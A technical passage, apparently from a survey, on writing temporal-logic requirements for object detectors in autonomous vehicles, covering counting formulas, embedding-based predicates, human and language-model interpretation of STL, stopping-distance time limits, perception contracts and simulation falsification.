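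LogSTOP is still sensitive to repeated errors. In one search, the detector wrongly reported a person being lifted in four consecutive frames, with a score of 0.746, and an irrelevant video ranked first. In another, the score for "writing" never exceeded 0.097, and the first relevant video ranked 51st.

### Which measure to use

These tests were about identifying what was in the video, so a dip in the score was noise and smoothing it away was right. A confidence requirement is meant to check whether the detector's output was good enough, and the dip may be the fault it should catch. If a planner ignores pedestrians detected with confidence below 0.6, a single frame at 0.1 matters however high the average is. LogSTOP could still accept the track, and the dip would count for less as the stretch of high scores got longer.

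Minimum-based robustness is the suitable measure for deciding whether a requirement is met, because it gives a pass or fail result with a margin and works with thresholds and time windows. LogSTOP is well suited to searching a large archive for likely examples of an event, or to ranking the tracks that fell below a required minimum confidence so that an engineer sees the longest and deepest losses of confidence first.

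Sorting failures of the two-threshold rule is harder. LogSTOP has no time windows or numerical thresholds, so an engineer would first have to extract the five frames after each trigger and score them separately. Its rankings are also easiest to interpret when a higher detector score can only help or only hurt a formula's result. In the two-threshold rule, a higher score can do either. For example, raising a frame's score from 0.69 to 0.75 can turn a pass into a failure because the rule then applies to the frames that follow.

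## Which properties are easy to write and which are hard

How hard a property is to write depends on what its formula needs from the trace.

| What the property needs | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on one track | Confidence stays above 0.6 | One short STL formula |
| Comparison across frames or objects | Each box overlaps the same object's previous box | Extra signals in STL, or quantifiers in TQTL or STPL |
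| Counting | The class is correct in at least 4 of 5 frames | A long list of cases, or an extra signal |
| Ground truth | The detector finds every pedestrian | Labels, or a second sensor as a partial substitute |
| A concept with no number behind it | The road ahead is a building site | A trained model that supplies a number |

Most of the consistency and confidence rules in the previous sections need only numbers from one track or comparisons across frames and objects. Counting makes a formula long, but the trace contains everything the formula needs. Rules about a missed pedestrian or a building site are harder because the trace lacks the information they need, and rewording the formula doesn't help.

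### Correct in at least 4 of 5 frames

The requirement from the Tempe crash, that an object must keep its class, may be too strict for a real detector. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing it so that the class has to be right in at least 4 of 5 frames. STL has no operator that counts, so a formula has to list the ways of getting four frames right. For track 2 in the KITTI recording, with "cyclist" as the right class, c0 to c4 stand for the current frame and the next four:

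```
c0 = cyclist2
c1 = eventually[0.03 s, 0.05 s] cyclist2
c2 = eventually[0.07 s, 0.09 s] cyclist2
c3 = eventually[0.11 s, 0.13 s] cyclist2
c4 = eventually[0.15 s, 0.17 s] cyclist2

always[0, 0.05 s] (
    (c1 and c2 and c3 and c4) or (c0 and c2 and c3 and c4)
 or (c0 and c1 and c3 and c4) or (c0 and c1 and c2 and c4)
 or (c0 and c1 and c2 and c3) )
```

Each case leaves out one frame, which is allowed to be wrong. The outer window covers frames 0 and 1, the only ones with four frames after them. The formula is false because frames 0 to 4 contain only three cyclist labels, and so do frames 1 to 5. (One of the two wrong frames is due to an identity switch.)

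Five cases are manageable, but "at least 8 of 10" has 45, and "at least 20 of 25", or 80 per cent of one second at this frame rate, has 53,130. A helper signal avoids having to list the cases. For each frame, a script records how many of the five frames starting there have the class cyclist, and the formula becomes "always[0, 0.05 s] count2 > 3.5". The threshold is 3.5 because with a threshold of 4, a count of 4 would give a robustness of exactly zero, which does not show whether the requirement is met.

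The choice of helper signal matters more when the property concerns a number. Suppose the confidence of track 2 must exceed 0.6 in at least 4 of 5 frames. In frames 0 to 4, the margins are 0.15, −0.03, 0.05, −0.01 and 0.20. With the list of cases, we take the minimum within each case and then the maximum over the cases. The result is always the second-smallest margin, here −0.01. Frames 1 to 5 give the same value.

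| Version | Size of the formula | Robustness on track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| List of cases | 20 comparisons | −0.01 |
| Number of frames above 0.6, compared with 3.5 | 1 comparison | −0.5 |
| Fourth-highest confidence of the five, compared with 0.6 | 1 comparison | −0.01 |

The count shows that the track is one frame short, but not that a confidence of 0.59 only just missed the threshold. The fourth-highest confidence preserves that margin, and the same method works for windows of any length. Every helper signal has the disadvantage of moving part of the requirement into a script. Someone reading the formula can't see how long the window is or how the script treats a missing detection, and a bug in the script can change the verdict while the formula stays the same.

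If the rule allows only one error in any five frames, plain STL has a short version that needs no script:

```
always (not cyclist2 implies always[0.03 s, 0.17 s] cyclist2)
```

Two errors within the same five frames are at most four frames apart, so it's enough to require four correct frames after every error. For two permitted errors in ten frames, nesting plain STL windows in this way fails, because each window starts its own clock. STPL can store the frame number of the first error as x and use it further down:

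```
always x. ( error implies next always (
            error implies next always (
            F − x ≤ 9 implies not error ) ) )
```

Here "next" moves to the following frame and counts as true if there is none. Each further permitted error adds one line.

Counting objects within a frame requires quantifiers. The formula "exists A: exists B: (A ≠ B and class(A) = class(B))" requires two objects of the same class, and frames 0, 2 and 3 satisfy it. Requiring a third object adds another quantifier and two more inequalities, and every added quantifier increases the computing time. Rates are also hard to express. One requirement from Hekmatnejad and colleagues allows confidence to fall if the frame rate drops below 10 per second. To write it, they had to add a division function that the grammar of STPL does not include.

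### Every pedestrian is detected

No formula on detector output alone can require the detector to find every pedestrian. A recording of an empty street and a recording of the same street with a pedestrian the detector never reports can produce identical output traces. A formula's truth depends only on the trace, so every formula has the same truth value on both recordings. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume in most of their example requirements that the detector always detects objects, and note that relaxing their assumptions would make the formulas more complex.

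With labels in the trace, the requirement is easy to write. A script can add each labelled pedestrian to the frame as an object of a separate class, "true pedestrian". An STPL formula that gives the detector half a second is then:

```
always x. for all L: ( class(L) = true pedestrian implies
    eventually ( τ − x ≤ 0.5 and exists D: (
        class(D) = pedestrian and box(D) overlaps box(L) ) ) )
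```

The formula picks L without "@", so box(L) follows the labelled person from frame to frame. The check should leave out the last half second of the recording, because the recording may end before the detector's allotted time is up.

There are no labels on the road, but a second sensor can reveal some of the objects a camera detector misses. A rule could require every person-sized cluster of lidar points on the drivable surface to have a matching camera box. The formula would be short, but grouping the points into clusters almost takes a second detector, and a bin at the kerb forms a cluster too. Hekmatnejad and colleagues formalise the opposite check, in which a car detected to the left of the camera car must have lidar points inside its three-dimensional box unless something hides it. This check finds boxes that contain no lidar points, so it doesn't reveal objects that the detector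 missed.

The other substitute is to check for sudden appearances, since an object that first shows up close to the car was probably there before. The STPL rule for oncoming cars exposed the missed car in nuScenes this way. A second-sensor check could not have found that car because it had no lidar points.

The distance at first detection also shows roughly how long the miss lasted. Suppose a detector normally finds pedestrians at 40 metres. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second first detects a standing pedestrian at 15 metres, and nothing blocked the view, the detector missed that person for about 2.5 seconds. But a child who steps out from behind a van also appears suddenly, so the rule needs an exception for hidden areas. That exception will excuse some real misses beside parked vehicles. If neither the camera nor the lidar ever registers a pedestrian, both substitutes fail.

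### Several classes for one object

Recording only one class per detection, as in the KITTI table, hides near ties. If an object scores 0.48 as a cyclist and 0.47 as a pedestrian, a tiny change in the image can reverse the order. The trace then shows a change of class that looks the same as one caused by a large shift in the scores.

A rule such as "at least one class scores above 0.8" needs a quantifier over classes, which STPL lacks. Such quantifiers belong to first-order temporal logics, a more general family of languages, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues left them to future work.

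With three classes, an engineer can do without the quantifier by writing out the alternatives. For track 2, with one signal per class, the requirement is:

```
always ( car_score2 > 0.8 or cyclist_score2 > 0.8
      or pedestrian_score2 > 0.8 )
```

With 80 classes this becomes tedious, and a rule that compares every pair of classes would need thousands of terms. A helper signal is again the practical solution. To handle near ties, a script can compute the difference between the two highest scores, and the rule against class changes can apply only when that difference exceeds, say, 0.2.

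### Concepts without a number

A robot's specification may require the gripper not to drop an object before reaching the box. "Holding an object" is not a measured quantity, so the usual approach is to train a separate classifier for each such concept. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), which Kapoor and colleagues presented in May 2026, uses reference images instead of classifiers.

ETL uses an encoder, a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A good encoder gives similar scenes similar embeddings. To define a predicate, the engineer chooses one or more reference images of the concept, a way to measure distance between embeddings, and a threshold. The predicate is true when the distance between the embeddings of the current camera image and a reference image is below the threshold. To describe something the robot must avoid, the engineer negates the predicate.

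In the paper's example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four frames, the distances to the nearest reference image are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The robustness of each frame is the threshold minus the distance. "Always not grasped" has a robustness of about −0.02 because the last frame violates it, and the gripper does hold the object in that frame. ETL has "always", "eventually" and "until" without time windows, so it can't directly express "within half a second".

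The results depend heavily on the threshold, and Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to set it. Both need recordings with each frame labeled for whether the concept is present.

The first method tries each distance in these recordings as a threshold and keeps the one with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

The other method uses conformal prediction. For each recording, it finds the frames where the concept is present and takes the largest distance among them, which belongs to the frame that is hardest to recognise. It then sorts these values from n recordings and picks the one at position k:

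k = (1 − α) · (n + 1), rounded up

For 40 recordings and α = 0.1, this is the 37th smallest value. The predicate then has at least a 90 per cent chance of recognising every frame that shows the concept in a new recording made under the same conditions.

This guarantee covers misses but not false alarms, so it is useful when the concept is a danger. If the concept is "the road is clear", a threshold that recognises every clear road may also accept some that are not clear.

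Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with ground truth in a simple simulation of a car that steers towards goals and around an obstacle. With the F1 threshold, the results per frame were:

| Concept | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement with ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car has reached the goal | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 98.6% |
| Car is near the obstacle | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 96.5% |

The agreement with ground truth overstates the monitor's performance because the car was at the goal in only about 5 per cent of frames, judging by the precision and recall. A monitor that never reported the goal would have agreed about 95 per cent of the time. Almost a third of the alarms for the obstacle were false. The conformal threshold raised recall for the goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision to 0.79, but changed little for the obstacle. ETL also correctly determined in every test run whether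 the car had visited two goals in the right order.

On three simulated tasks with robot arms, ETL averaged an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the better of two existing methods that also use embeddings. Its scores ranged from 0.96 for picking up and placing an object to 0.59 for sorting blocks. On five recordings of real robots, ETL averaged 0.81 and got the order of the steps right in four. A small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, averaged 0.39, but it dates from 2024 and is a weak baseline.

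Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot fully interpret the predicates, and that monitoring works only if the encoder separates the relevant concepts. They did not test ETL on road scenes or object detectors. A distant pedestrian fills so little of a camera image that a change of light may alter the embedding more than the pedestrian does. ETL therefore looks more promising for properties of a whole scene, such as whether it shows a building site or heavy fog, than for individual detections. A detector's specification could use such a predicate as a condition, for example to apply a lower confidence limit in fog.

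### Can people tell what a formula allows?

A formula can be easy to write and still not mean what its author intended. Supporters of temporal logic often call it interpretable. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers that make this claim and found that none had tested it on people.

They then ran a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic. Each participant saw 30 game positions on a grid, in which a blue player had to fetch a flag and bring it home without getting caught. An STL formula restricted the moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

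On average, participants got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas in the pool guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered "guaranteed win" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer, and they were wrong more often than right when a formula allowed a loss. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The format (raw formula, indented English version or decision tree) made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English.

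In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples would help. The 55 participants each judged ten formulas in a similar game, but with only two possible answers. One group only gave answers. The other two groups first had to draw routes that supported their answer, either three that satisfied the formula and won or one that satisfied the formula and lost. For one of these two groups, a program checked whether each route satisfied the formula.

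| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, without a check | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with a check | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and the overall average was 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50. These figures leave out eight people who gave up and four who took part in a think-aloud version. The result isn't comparable with the 45 per cent in the earlier study, because that study offered three answers. In the group without a check, 34 per cent of the routes did not satisfy the formula, which means many participants were reasoning from wrong examples.

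Both studies used an invented game and a single session, and many of the participants were beginners. An engineer who works with a detector every day knows far better what can go wrong. But an engineer approving a specification faces essentially the same task, which is to judge all the traces a formula allows. Judging a single trace seems easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed a study by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic decided whether a given trace satisfied a formula. These participants did better than the players of the flag game, though they had more training and only two answers to choose from.

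Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers edge cases, such as traces that satisfy a formula with very low robustness. For a detector, these could be short sequences of boxes that barely pass. A reviewer who sees a pedestrian vanish in a passing sequence will notice the problem sooner than one who reads nested "implies" operators.

### PyFoReL and translation from English

The simplest aid is a more familiar notation. Anderson and colleagues developed PyFoReL in 2022, a Python-inspired language for writing STPL requirements in the code editor Visual Studio Code. Hekmatnejad and colleagues recommend it for people with little experience of formal requirements, but they don't report testing whether it reduces mistakes. An editor can catch a missing bracket or an undeclared variable, but the flag-game results suggest that a more familiar notation will help less when a formula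 is valid but doesn't mean what its writer intended.

Language models can translate English requirements into formulas, and they do it well when the formulas are short and contain no numbers. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports exact matches with GPT-4o for 94.5 to 96.7 per cent of the requirements in three standard collections. Those formulas are in linear temporal logic and use abstract placeholders.

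STL is harder because the model also has to get signals, units and time windows right. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example where "half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" become 1,800 seconds, 3,048 metres and 102.89 metres per second. Their system is a small four-billion-parameter model that calls separate tools for such calculations. They tested it on STL-Bench, a new collection of engineering requirements, and tested a version without tools on the older DeepSTL collection, whose sentences come from a fixed grammar.

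| System | DeepSTL, automatic check | STL-Bench in English, automatic check | STL-Bench in English, human check | Hand-written requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 81% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 26% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 57% | 31% | 50% | 51% |

The automatic check compares each formula with a reference answer and rejects many that are written differently but mean the same thing, which is why Claude's score doubled when people judged 100 of the cases. Even then, about half of the formulas were wrong. Those from the general-purpose models often contained nonexistent operators, conversion errors or the wrong signals. ReasonSTL mostly failed on ambiguous events. For example, "when the confidence drops below 0.6" can refer to the moment of crossing or to every frame below the threshold. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do much better,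 but the engineer will still have to specify which meaning is intended.

A person therefore still has to check the translation, as *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) also points out. Reading the formula is a weak safeguard, given how poorly people judged formulas in the flag games, and running it on a few recordings with known verdicts is a better one. The same paper describes efficiently checking a whole set of STL requirements for contradictions as an open problem.

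One could also skip the formula and ask a language model which frames of a recording match an English description. *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams* (Anderson, Hoxha and colleagues, April 2026) measured how well this works. Its framework, FESTS, starts from queries in a formal pattern language. For example, "[car][car]" matches two successive frames that each contain a car, and a quantifier can require it to be the same car. A program finds the matching frames, which serve as the correct answers for training and testing. The language model gets the query in English and a list of labelled objects for up to 16 frames.

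Training on about 27,000 such examples raised a three-billion-parameter model's F1 score per frame from 48.5 to 87.5 per cent. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, reached 84.8 per cent. But the trained model found exactly the right set of frames for only 64.5 per cent of queries, and for 53.1 per cent of those that follow the same or all objects over time. Its share of exact answers fell from 67.6 per cent with 4 frames to 44.0 per cent with 16. FESTS has no automatic translation from English into its pattern language, so people still have to write the queries by hand, and these errors arise in answering them. For checking a requirement, it is safer to write a formula and evaluate it with a program, because the program computes the answer instead of predicting it.

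*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which the user doesn't write or read formulas. The software starts with up to millions of candidate formulas and shows the user example traces. The user labels each trace as acceptable or not and, if possible, answers questions in plain English. After each label, the software removes all the candidates that are inconsistent with it.

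This method could settle many of the choices that cause trouble in detector specifications. For example, a single label on track 3, which has a gap in frame 4, would be enough to choose between the "and" and "implies" versions of the rule that confidence must stay above 0.6. The method uses linear temporal logic on finite traces, which has no numerical thresholds or time windows, so an engineer would still have to choose values such as the 0.6 threshold separately.

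## Setting time limits and thresholds from what the vehicle must do

How quickly a detector must report a pedestrian depends on the vehicle's speed, its brakes and its planner, the software that decides when to brake. Engineers who set the limit at half a second should be able to justify it from these factors. Fitting the limit to recorded drives only shows how quickly the detector usually reports pedestrians.

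### A time limit from the stopping distance

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 15² / (2 · 6) = 18.75 metres. If a pedestrian standing in the lane first becomes visible at 40 metres, the car can travel another 21.25 metres before it has to brake, which takes 1.42 seconds. The planner acts only on a detection that has lasted 0.5 seconds, and then needs 0.4 seconds to apply the brakes. That leaves 0.52 seconds, so the detection must begin within about half a second. In general:

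latest start = sight distance / speed − speed / (2 · deceleration) − holding time − reaction time

In STL, the requirement is:

```
always ( appears implies
    eventually[0, 0.5 s] always[0, 0.5 s] detected )
```

The signal "appears" is true in the frame where a labelled pedestrian in the car's path first comes into view, and "detected" is true while the detector reports that pedestrian. If the two inner operators were swapped, a detection that flickers on once every half second would satisfy the formula, even though this planner would never act on it.

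If detection starts at 0.5 seconds, braking starts at 1.4 seconds. By then the car has travelled 21 metres, so it stops 25 centimetres short of the pedestrian. That margin is too small to cover the delay caused by the camera's frame rate. At 25 frames a second, a pedestrian can first appear in the recording up to 0.04 seconds after coming into view, and the car travels 60 centimetres in that time. A limit of 0.47 seconds allows for the delay.

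The same calculation gives other thresholds. If the planner ignores detections with a confidence below 0.6, then "detected" must mean a confidence of at least 0.6, whether or not the scores are calibrated. The detection must also begin while the pedestrian is at least 32.25 metres away, which is the stopping distance plus 0.9 seconds of travel. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 38 pixels high at that distance. At this speed, a confidence rule that exempts small boxes should therefore not exempt any pedestrian taller than 38 pixels.

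The limit shrinks quickly as the car goes faster.

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Time until the car must brake (s) | Latest start of the detection (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 3.17 | 2.27 |
| 13 | 14.1 | 1.99 | 1.09 |
| 15 | 18.8 | 1.42 | 0.52 |
| 17 | 24.1 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 0.33 | −0.57 |

Above about 17.2 metres per second, the limit is negative, so even a detector that reports the pedestrian in the first frame is too late. The car then has to drive more slowly, detect pedestrians from further away or act on shorter detections.

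STL time windows are constants, so they can't shrink as the car speeds up. One solution is to write a separate formula for each range of speeds, using the limit for the fastest speed in the range. Another is to compare distances:

```
always ( distance < 0.4 · speed + speed² / 12
    implies historically[0, 0.5 s] detected )
```

The right-hand side of the comparison is the distance at which the planner must decide to brake, which is 24.75 metres at 15 metres per second. By the time the vehicle is that close to a person, the detection must have lasted half a second. The formula needs an exception for people who step out closer than that, because no detector could satisfy it in those cases.

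The limit depends heavily on assumptions about the road and the planner. On a wet road where the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the limit at 15 m/s is negative. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of pedestrian safety, makes more generous assumptions. It counts a collision as avoided if the detection comes early enough for braking at 7.72 metres per second squared. It requires detection in three consecutive frames and allows 25 milliseconds for communication and processing. With these values and 25 frames a second, the limit in the example would be 1.59 seconds, three times as long. Most of the difference comes from the shorter holding and reaction times.

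*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) applied a similar limit to a real car approaching a stop sign at 25 mph while a person partly blocked the view. It compared the detector's confidence with a threshold of 0.75 and the car's position with a stopping distance of 19 metres. The detection came too late, and the study classed the run as unsafe.

### From detection rates to the chance of a safe stop

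The STL formula determines whether the car passes on one approach to one pedestrian. A manufacturer also needs to know how often the car will pass. At 25 frames a second, the half-second rule requires 13 detections in a row, starting no later than the 13th frame. If the detector finds the pedestrian in 95 per cent of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of such a run is 82 per cent. Raising the detection rate to 99 per cent raises that chance to 98 per cent.

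Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray do this kind of calculation for a whole vehicle in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023). In their example, a car approaches a crossing on a road divided into cells. If a pedestrian is waiting at the crossing, the car must stop in the cell before it. Otherwise, the car must not stop. They write these rules in linear temporal logic.

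They start from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the detector reported each class for each true class. Because detection varies with distance, they make a separate matrix for every 10 metres. Badithela's thesis chapter, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, gives the counts for PointPillars, a lidar detector, on nuScenes. For pedestrians, they come to:

| Distance | Pedestrians | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as another object | Missed |
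|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 m | 2,907 | 64% | 2% | 34% |
| 11 to 20 m | 8,222 | 66% | 1% | 33% |
| 21 to 30 m | 6,887 | 62% | 3% | 35% |
| 31 to 40 m | 5,484 | 60% | 7% | 33% |

These percentages become the probabilities in a Markov chain. Given the car's position and speed and the detector's report, the controller determines the next position and speed, so each step has the same probability as the report that leads to it. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all the runs that satisfy the temporal-logic formula.

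An ordinary confusion matrix counts every missed pedestrian as an error, even though a car that stops for one person in a group also stops for the rest. Badithela and colleagues therefore replace the classes with statements relevant to the planner, such as "there is a pedestrian in this distance band". This can be too lenient, because the detector can be marked correct for finding a pedestrian beside the car while missing one in front. To address this, the thesis chapter also divides each band by direction, into patches about as wide as a car. Where pedestrians were the only objects within 10 metres, the detector was right 72 per cent of the time using distance alone and 65 per cent using the smaller patches.

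The conference paper tested YOLOv3, a camera detector that had not been trained on nuScenes. The detector found only 31 of 152 pedestrians within 10 metres, and the car had about a 20 per cent probability of meeting its requirements at the lowest top speed. Using a separate matrix for each distance roughly doubled that probability at low speeds. In a test with randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 1 once the detector found more than 99 per cent of pedestrians.

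Higher recall did not always help, because the car must also avoid unnecessary stops. In the thesis chapter's model, a detector with 90 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision mistakes an obstacle for a pedestrian 5 per cent of the time. Raising recall to 99 per cent while precision falls to 60 per cent increases that figure to 33 per cent.

The method's main weakness is that the Markov chain draws a new, independent detection error at every step, so it cannot distinguish scattered misses from one long gap. The method also leaves out tracking and assumes that the pedestrian stands still and that the pedestrian's position is available to the car.

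### A minimum detection rate to give to a supplier

The calculation also works in reverse. In another example in *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, the car must behave correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99 · (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crossing, from 1 to 10 units. By trying many detection rates, the researchers found a lower bound for their controller. If the detector finds a share TP of pedestrians, and TP is at least 0.6, the probability of correct behaviour is at least 1.58 · TP − 0.622. The detector must therefore satisfy:

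1.58 · TP − 0.622 ≥ 0.99 · (1 − 0.1d), so TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

The detector must find at least 96 per cent of pedestrians at a distance of 1 unit and about 71 per cent at 5 units. Beyond 6.7 units, the minimum is 60 per cent. The team can give these figures to its developers, who can test the detector against them without the rest of the car.

The figures are too weak for a real road, because the required probability drops to about 50 per cent at 5 units and to zero at 10. The straight-line bound guarantees only 95.8 per cent even for a perfect detector, so this controller contract could not support a target above that.

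### Perception contracts

A detection rate suits a yes-or-no question, but a planner also uses measurements such as the distance to the car ahead. A perception contract limits the error in these measurements. For each true state of the vehicle, it gives a set of values that the perception system may output. For example, it might allow an estimate between 27 and 33 metres when the true distance is 30 metres.

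*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) requires a contract to satisfy conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the real perception system's outputs stay within the permitted set. Correctness means that the vehicle remains safe whatever permitted values the controller receives. If both hold, the vehicle is safe, and nobody has to analyse the neural network.

A wide contract is easy to conform to but may allow a crash, and in some weather no useful contract may exist. The team's algorithm, DaRePC, looks for conditions in which one does:

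1. It samples vehicle states and environments, runs the perception system on them, and fits a contract that contains a chosen share of the outputs.
2. It calculates a region containing every state the vehicle could reach with outputs that the contract allows.
3. If that region always stays within the safety limits, it returns the contract and the environments it covers.
4. If the region lies entirely outside the limits at some moment, it returns the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
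5. If the region lies partly outside, it splits the set of starting states, removes environments where perception errors are large, fits a new contract and repeats the check.

Li and colleagues tested it on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts about 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and has to stay within a series of shrinking rectangles. The environment varies in the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. They wanted a contract that holds for 90 per cent of outputs, with a sampling error of at most 1 percentage point and 99.9 per cent confidence in that figure. The number of samples this takes is:

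n = −ln 0.001 / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 34,500

DaRePC used 40,000 samples. After 12 refinements, it found a contract that contained 92.4 per cent of the sampled outputs and kept the aircraft within its limits. All 30 test landings in the accepted conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 in the rejected conditions were not. The algorithm also revealed a problem that a simple brightness limit would miss. With normal ambient light and the sun at certain angles, glare on the runway prevented the system from finding its reference points, but in dimmer light the same sun angles helped.

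The safety proof assumes that every output conforms to the contract, but in the 30 safe landings, 410 of about 30,000 outputs did not, or roughly 14 per landing. The aircraft evidently tolerated these errors in the simulations, but the proof does not cover them.

Extending the method to an object detector requires a way to handle missed objects, because a missing detection has no distance error to limit. The contract would have to permit "no detection" at some distances, and the controller would have to remain safe when that happens. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) improves the error bounds by using conformal prediction to vary them with the vehicle's state, and combines them with a calculation of the states the vehicle can reach.

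### Correcting perception while driving

A contract starts from the true state, which a car on the road does not know. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, September 2026) starts from the perception system's output instead. For each output, its software estimates which true states could have produced it and gives the controller the riskiest one. If the measured gap to the car ahead is 30 metres but the true gap could be from 24 to 36, the controller acts as if it were 24.

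The tests used a driving simulator with 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 runs were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe with a camera-based system, all of them in fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 runs safe (73 per cent), and the corrected runs took only 2.8 per cent longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

In the other 12, the true state was at some point outside the estimated set, so the controller accounted for the wrong risks. The three controllers differed only in how they steered, but the correction made all 15 unsafe runs safe with one controller and only 6 of 15 with another. A detector requirement derived for one controller may therefore be too weak for another.

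### Searching simulations for failures

Contracts and confusion matrices need a model of the perception system's errors. Falsification, an older approach, searches for simulated drives in which the whole vehicle breaks its requirement. In 2018, Tuncali and colleagues simulated a street with parked cars and a jaywalking pedestrian, and varied 16 properties, including the colours and models of the cars, the fog and the pedestrian's walking speed. Their STL requirement was that the vehicle must not hit anything while moving.

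Even with only a few values for each property, the scene has about 31 billion versions. Tuncali's team first ran 47 tests chosen so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. They then searched positions and speeds near those in the tests with robustness closest to zero. With 200 simulations each, this method found more borderline cases than random testing.

In one of the 47 tests, the detector had trouble detecting a white car ahead, but the test car steered round it. The search kept the colours and models the same and changed only the positions and speeds. It found a version in which similar detection failures led to a rear-end collision.

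In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) used such failures to redesign the controller. Their loop starts with a simple model in which perception is perfect and finds a controller that is safe under that model. A program then searches a realistic simulator for failures. The loop uses data from these failures to add perception errors to the simple model, including where they occur and how large they are. It then designs a new controller and repeats the process until the search finds no more failures.

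In one example, a car had to brake for traffic cones without being hit from behind. A neural network detected the cones, and the system estimated their distance from the size of their bounding boxes. The first controller relied on any estimate below 25 metres. The search found failures in which the cones were much further away than estimated, so the car braked too early and the car behind hit it. In other failures, a broken-down car had nearly the same colour as the cones.

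The final controller used the estimate only below 16.5 metres. At longer distances, it slowed to 7.6 metres per second as soon as it detected cones. Stopping from that speed in 16.5 metres requires a deceleration of 1.75 metres per second squared, well within the model's maximum of 2.5. The 16.5-metre threshold came from 40 failures in a simulator. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that failures may exist even if a search finds none.

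### Specify the detector or the whole vehicle

All of these methods connect the detector to the vehicle, but engineers disagree about which of them the formal requirement should describe.

Specifying the detector gives its supplier a requirement it can guarantee, such as that a detection will begin within half a second under stated conditions. The manufacturer can reject a detector that fails. The supplier can't guarantee that a car will never hit anyone, because other companies write the planner and make the brakes. Miao and colleagues add that specifications are the basis for unit tests and modular design in ordinary software. If a detector test fails, engineers know which part to repair, whereas a simulated crash may have several causes. Testing parts separately can also save effort. Under reasonable assumptions, *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool that combines tests and proofs of individual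 components, gave stronger results on two example systems than testing the whole system with the same budget.

Those who would write requirements only for the vehicle argue that nobody can define a correct detection well enough. Badithela and colleagues consider it impractical to write formal requirements for object detection in city traffic, but easy to require a safe distance from the car ahead. Many detection errors are also harmless. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), for example, counts a missed object as safety-critical only if it is closer than the distance the car needs to keep. A supplier that has to eliminate every miss may spend its effort on detecting pedestrians far from the road.

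A vehicle can also fail when every component seems to work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that failures often come from unsafe interactions between components, or from a series of decisions that each look plausible. The car in the Tempe crash waited one second before braking, by design. Adding one second to the reaction time in the 15 m/s example reduces the time limit from 0.52 to −0.48 seconds, so no detector could make the car in that example safe.

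Advocates of vehicle-level requirements are right that the vehicle's behavior is what finally matters. Because some detection errors are harmless, a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian" is unsuitable, but a detector requirement can still be derived from the vehicle's needs. Tuncali's white car also shows the risk of dismissing an error because one test ended well. The detection failures were harmless only at particular positions and speeds, and a vehicle-level test would expose them only if it included the dangerous positions and speeds.

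One way to narrow a detector requirement is to apply it only where a missed object would change the planner's decision. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) find these places by putting imaginary objects around the car and recording where each would change the decision. They use the result to choose which parts of an image to check more closely. Their system used 22 to 27 per cent of the pixels that a full high-resolution check needs and led to the same decision in about 98 per cent of frames.

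A specification could use the same map to require detection only in those places, but it would have to account for groups of objects. For example, if two pedestrians would each make the car brake hard, the car will still brake hard when the detector misses one of them, but missing both could be fatal.

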